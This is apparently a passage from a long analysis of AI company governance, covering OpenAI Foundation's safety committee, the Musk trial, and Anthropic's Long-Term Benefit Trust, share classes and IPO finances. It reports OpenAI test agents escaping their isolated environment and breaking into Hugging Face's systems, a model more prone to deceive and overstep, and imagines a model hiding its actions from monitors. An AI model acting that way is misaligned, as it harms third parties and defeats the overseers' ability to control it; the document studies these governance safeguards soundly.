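Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked a federal court to find that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. His lawyer compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. Altman and OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

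On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

The verdict made a stock market listing easier but did not settle whether the charity should have given up the cap. It also left the public depending largely on the two attorneys general to hold OpenAI to its promises. Musk had a commercial interest in weakening a rival, but his lawsuit led OpenAI's directors to testify under oath, and their testimony provides some of the best evidence about how the Foundation uses its powers.

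### Who decides on a release

The chief executive, or someone designated to act for him, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but the Preparedness Framework lets management reject its advice. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt a release, even if the model has met the company's own safety standards.

Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would have to overrule a decision they are responsible for. They also know what a delay would cost. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

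*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July 2026. They serve on both of OpenAI's boards. Their companies are significant OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. A customer may want a better model sooner, though a bank also has a lot to lose from an unreliable one.

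Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The Delaware Department of Justice required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

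Paul Christiano filled that place in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he later evaluated AI models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the safety committee. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes his view that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

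Someone who says this when he joins is unlikely to approve a release just to help a funding round. His resignation would also attract wide attention, which gives him more influence than his single vote. But he and Kolter could still be outvoted. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's other three members also sat on the company's board, and if those three are still on the committee, they make up a majority.

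### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. At other times, its requests for more information had caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that the nonprofit's control was real, but Kolter was under oath, and he described specific actions.

The public doesn't know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The delays may have come before the restructuring, since Kolter told reporters in 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Requests that management accepts are also a weak test of whether the committee can overrule it. There is no public record of the committee halting a release against management's wishes, or of it trying and failing.

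In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the decision as a delay and attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

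Like that month's pause in training, the decision is good evidence that OpenAI would accept a costly delay during a funding round. It is weaker evidence that the Foundation's control works, because OpenAI might have done the same with an ordinary board. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part, and any role the committee played is not public.

The committee also has to find out about a problem before it can act. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain describes the warnings before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own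 models were responsible.

Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The models had not been released, so the committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the incident. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it would have to hear about problems within days to prevent an incident like this one.

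That would be hard for a committee of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the committee had any staff of its own, and by September 2026 the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description leaves out the Foundation's duty to supervise the company.

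The Foundation would be wise to pay for investigators itself, and it can afford to. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, and fifty specialist investigators costing $1 million each would use 5% of that. If the company provides them, as the agreements require, then during a funding squeeze the company would be paying people whose job is to look for reasons to delay its products.

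### If an investor demanded control

If OpenAI were close to running out of cash, an investor might offer to rescue it on condition that the Foundation give up its power over the directors. In an ordinary public-benefit corporation, the board and a majority of shareholders could accept such an offer, but at OpenAI the Foundation would also have to consent and the attorneys general would have to receive notice.

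The Foundation's directors would know that refusing might lead to bankruptcy, where creditors and a judge would have a lot of influence over who got the models. In 2024, when OpenAI was in much less trouble, it proposed giving up the nonprofit's control and changed the plan only after two state officials intervened. Those officials might find it harder to object during a crisis, because part of their job is to protect the charity's assets. Those assets are largely OpenAI shares, and a rescue might be the only way to keep them from becoming worthless.

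A stock market listing raises a milder version of the same problem. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing planned for 2027. If OpenAI writes these powers into the terms of its first public share sale, later investors will find it harder to claim they did not expect them.

The Foundation could also pay for safety research that the company cut. But its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and if OpenAI's valuation halved, the stake would lose about $100 billion in value just when the research needed funding. Selling shares then would compete with OpenAI's own fundraising. The Foundation would do better to sell some shares while investors are still keen to buy, and keep the cash for safety research and its own investigators.

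## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' controlling share

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so it loses money when a delayed release lowers the company's value. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake, choose most of its directors. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, its seven founders have held a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes. Outside investors therefore have little formal power to make Anthropic cut safety spending. The founders have much more, because they can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees agree.

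### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. According to the lawyers who drafted it, the founders wanted the trust because they thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that little yet restrained the companies building it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a plan for five trustees to choose some of the directors at first and eventually most of them. The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

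The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. Investors have no say in these appointments, so the arrangement depends on the trustees choosing well. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that it was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also pointed out that Anthropic's founders had helped to select the first trustees, which could either preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

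The trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By October he was no longer among the four trustees listed in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the fifth seat was empty. The four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors.

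None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The OpenAI Foundation, by comparison, has two directors who have spent years studying how AI models fail. Anthropic's trustees would probably need outside experts to tell them how serious a failed safety test was. But a former central banker is well qualified to judge whether a company really can't afford a delay.

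The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking any tie. For about five months, the trust lacked the board majority it was legally entitled to. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. A refusal could leave the board evenly divided again.

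### Who holds which votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of shares the company now has. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
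| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly large business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as Lichtenberg reports. Before the listing, investors who held preferred shares elected one director. The founders' single Class F share now decides the three seats that the trust doesn't fill, so outside investors no longer have a director of their own. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* described the plan while Anthropic was still asking its shareholders to approve it.

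The founders have this power although they own only about a tenth of the company. Each has roughly 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold nearly 1.7 billion of the company's approximately 17 billion shares of all classes. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still hold more than half of the general votes.

Founders who own 2% would gain little from a risky release compared with what the public might lose, and they would have less reason than ordinary owners to gamble. But each founder's 2% stake in Anthropic was still worth about $4 billion at the share offering price. Their reputations and their hopes for what AI can do probably affect their decisions more than a few percentage points of ownership.

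This structure blocks takeovers in which careful shareholders each sell to a careless bidder. Someone who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes and could not elect any directors. The structure also makes it harder to remove Anthropic's status as a public-benefit corporation, because that would normally require the support of the founders and at least one director elected by the trust.

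Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering, before a small dilution from extra shares. Neither has a general vote. If they sell Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain votes, but the new votes come out of the same 49.9%. The founders' share of the votes stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues.

### Who can overrule the trust

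Critics had suspected for years that the trust was weaker than it looked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Another forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, called the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. It suggested that fundraising and competition affected Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety commitments did.

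In early October the company's charter still didn't settle whether shareholders could override the trust. loops found nothing in it that would let them. The trust's special stock could be converted into ordinary shares, but only if the trust and large majorities of several groups of shareholders all agreed. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was private.

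A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported on the paper in June. Fried approves of this "kill switch". He expects that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in a certain direction but back off if investors strongly object.

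Fried's warning example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could defend the brand's social mission and whom it couldn't easily remove. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by American state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights, against the directors' wishes, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman.

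Two cases are not much evidence, and a dispute about Israel divides customers in a way that a delayed AI model would not. Still, Fried is probably right that trustees who push too hard can lose all their influence. But investors object most strongly when money is short, so a trust that followed his remedy and backed off whenever they objected would protect safety spending only when funding was plentiful.

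The listing seems to have ended outside investors' ability to overrule the trust by themselves, since all the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust together, presumably through the employees' Class E shares. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, likewise describes Class E as voting on a set of specified protections.

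How much this protects the trust depends partly on how many employees have to agree, and even a very high threshold might not be enough. About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, so a rule requiring 90% of employees to agree would not have saved OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but they also own shares, and they know the founders much better than they know the trustees.

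The prospectus answered some of the critics by confirming how many directors the trust elects and how trustees are chosen, and by showing that others can overrule the trust. It also rules out any trustee authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. Trustees can advise the company and choose and dismiss directors.

The charter in force in early October also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The warning could help if a company in trouble tried to sell its models the way Character.AI did. The requirement might not cover a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, in which most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft.

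### If the founders quarrel or leave

The founders vote their Class F share as a group. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to overturn a decision, three oppose them and one abstains. If 60% of Class A votes are in favour, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the decision is overturned. The outcome would then have been decided by the ordinary shareholders who hold Class A shares, who normally can't affect it.

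A severe funding shortage is one of the likelier causes of a quarrel among the founders, because some might want to protect the company's mission by slowing down and others by keeping it solvent. Such a quarrel would give investors real influence over Anthropic for the first time since the listing, probably while its share price was low.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave. Class A shareholders would then hold all the general votes and elect three directors. The trust would still elect four, because its own share never expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but that would be true only if nobody took over the founders' role in overruling it. If the Class A shareholders did, Anthropic would return to something like the arrangement Fried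 described, in which investors could remove the trust.

### Cash, growth and commitments

Anthropic is much better protected from a funding squeeze than OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Its accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion, but nearly all of that involved no cash leaving the company. Some investors held notes that would convert into shares, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the notes as a larger debt as the company became more valuable.

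Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz considered this a slowdown and attributed it largely to a period in which Anthropic's models did worse against its rivals' models. If a few months of weaker models can slow sales growth, Anthropic has a strong reason to hurry its next release, even when it has plenty of money.

The danger is Anthropic's compute commitments. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October and expected Anthropic to need more. Zinner reports that they had reached about $900 billion by the final prospectus in November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. That averages $17.7 billion a quarter, which is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and doesn't include salaries.

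Anthropic orders capacity long before it expects to use it, so its ability to pay depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Suppose revenue stays at the third-quarter rate, about $67 billion a year, and costs other than its commitments to buy capacity are $20 billion a year. With the proceeds of the November share offering, Anthropic would start with about $248 billion and use up about $24 billion in the first year. If the remaining $829 billion of commitments were spread evenly over the next nine years, it would then use up $45 billion a year, and the money would last about six years in all. If half of the $829 billion fell due within the first three of those nine years, the money would last only three and a half years in all.

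Either way, Anthropic has years rather than months to respond, and it could resell some of the computing it didn't need. OpenAI, which was already using up cash quickly, had less time. But new commitments can quickly use up a company's reserve, and Anthropic's commitments grew by roughly $100 billion in the few weeks between the two versions of the prospectus. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by *The Irish Times*, predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

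### The November share offering

Anthropic first planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but settled on $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the amount raised from the public at $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. After the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares they were entitled to, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and $26.0 billion from seven technology companies that bought Class N shares at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

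Trading began on 19 November. The shares closed that day just above $97, up 17% from the offering price, although American share indexes were at their lowest for seven months, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The next day the shares fell about 8% to close at $88.91, still 7% above the offering price.

Anthropic gave investors little control and still sold more than $100 billion of shares in a falling market, though investors might have paid even more for a company they could control. Shareholders had already accepted similar terms at other companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

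Anthropic could already have expected part of the $26 billion. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved the $20 billion of further financing it had promised, and AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards the $5 billion it had agreed to invest as Anthropic installed AMD chips. Zinner calculates that the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. The cash was still useful to Anthropic, because conditions that are easy to meet in a boom may be impossible in a slump.

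At least five of the seven buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom went further than the others by supplying equipment, offering loans to help Anthropic pay the rent on it, and buying about $1 billion of shares. This combination makes it the kind of supplier that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on amoral drift warned about. The suppliers' Class N shares give them no general votes, but their contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner has seen no sign that a supplier has used these contract rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

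A listed company also has to report its results every quarter. The founders can ignore complaints about a bad quarter more easily than most managers, since nobody can vote them out. The share price still matters to them, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may want to sell more stock.

### What the prospectus told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz says it also admits that the company does not fully maximise profits. But he thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety" in order to sound like a normal company.

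Playing down the chance that Anthropic will hold back a finished model for months could cause trouble later. Shareholders who had been plainly warned would have little ground for complaint if it did so. A vaguer warning makes it easier for them to claim that the company misled them, and directors who fear a lawsuit may hesitate to approve the delay. Amodei was less restrained at the stock exchange on 19 November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports him saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

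Mowshowitz finds the prospectus fairly clear on whether Anthropic would slow down alone. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it will carry out the rest of its proposal to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does the same. This matches the safety policy it adopted in February. Anthropic may still choose to slow down first, but it has declined to promise this to the public or its shareholders.

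Anthropic's business plan makes caution harder. Mowshowitz describes the plan's core as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's safety policy also calls for the most care in this kind of work, so a failed safety test would delay what investors are paying for.

### A failed safety test in a bad year

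An invented example shows how the parts of this structure would work together. A few years from now, Anthropic's sales have grown much less than it expected when it ordered its computing capacity. It has $25 billion in cash, about a tenth of what it had after the share offering. A new model is ready and would bring in $5 billion a month for the remaining eight months of the year. Then a safety test shows that the model sometimes hides what it is doing from the systems that monitor it. Fixing this will take four months.

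| Billions of dollars | Release now | Delay four months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | 180 | 180 |
| Revenue from the new model | 40 | 20 |
| Payments for computing | −190 | −190 |
| Other costs | −40 | −40 |
| Cash at the start | 25 | 25 |
| Cash at the end | 15 | −5 |

If Anthropic releases the model now, it gets through the year without help. If it waits, it has to find at least $5 billion.

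Amodei could order the delay himself, since the executives run the company day to day. Investors who objected couldn't replace him. The board could, but the trust elects four directors and the founders elect the other three through their share, so investors would have to persuade one of those two groups. A chief executive who wants to be careful is therefore more secure at Anthropic than at almost any other listed company.

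Suppose instead that Amodei wants to release the model, perhaps because he believes that a bankrupt Anthropic would leave the field to less careful rivals. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for the board to decide this. But a board can normally overrule its chief executive, so the four directors elected by the trust could insist on the delay if they all agreed. If one of them sided with Amodei, he would win by four votes to three. If one of their seats was empty instead, the vote would be tied at three, and Amodei would break the tie under the rules that loops described in October.

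Anthropic's safety policy also requires the trust's approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the point that rivals create risk whatever Anthropic does. Amodei's reasoning might well fall under this rule. He could avoid the rule by arguing that the fault is minor, and the trustees could respond by asking for an outside review of the company's risk report. But Anthropic wrote these rules for itself and can change them.

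The trustees could replace directors who they thought were giving in too easily. But they might not learn about the failed test in time, because they have other jobs and no part in running the company. New directors would also need at least a few days to understand the problem. The trust would do better to agree with its directors in advance that they will report any serious failed test to the trustees at once.

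The founders could then try to overrule the trust. At least four of the seven would have to agree, unless some had already left, and they would need the employees' support, which would probably decide the outcome. Employees who had seen the test results might refuse, and their refusal would carry great weight because they had so much money at stake. If they had heard only that the trustees were about to bankrupt the company, they would probably side with the founders. The trustees' chances would depend on whether they could show employees convincing evidence, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

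If investors still had any confidence in Anthropic, raising money would be the easiest part of the problem to solve. If its value had fallen 90%, to $150 billion, it could raise $5 billion by selling new shares equal to about 3% of the company. The new shares would be Class A and would not change the founders' or the trust's powers. The buyers could demand changes to Anthropic's structure, as OpenAI's investors did, but Anthropic has other ways to raise a small sum.

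Anthropic could also ask Google and AMD for the remaining $12.5 billion of their promised financing, to the extent that it met their conditions. AMD's part depends on the delivery and installation of chips, which a company short of customers might not want. Broadcom might lend Anthropic money for rent. Training fewer new models would free chips for paying customers but wouldn't reduce the bill. Anthropic has ruled out advertising in Claude for now, and it would take too long to build anyway.

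If the shortfall were larger, say $50 billion, the new shares sold at that price would make up a quarter of the enlarged company, and buyers might refuse to invest unless Anthropic released the model. Its suppliers would then have the most influence. They could agree to wait for payment, and those that own shares would have some reason to, since they would lose money if Anthropic failed. They could also exercise their contractual right to cut off the computing that Anthropic needs to serve its customers, and neither the trust nor the founders could use their votes to stop them. The directors have more control when Anthropic orders the computing, because they can reject commitments so large that the company could no longer afford a four-month delay.
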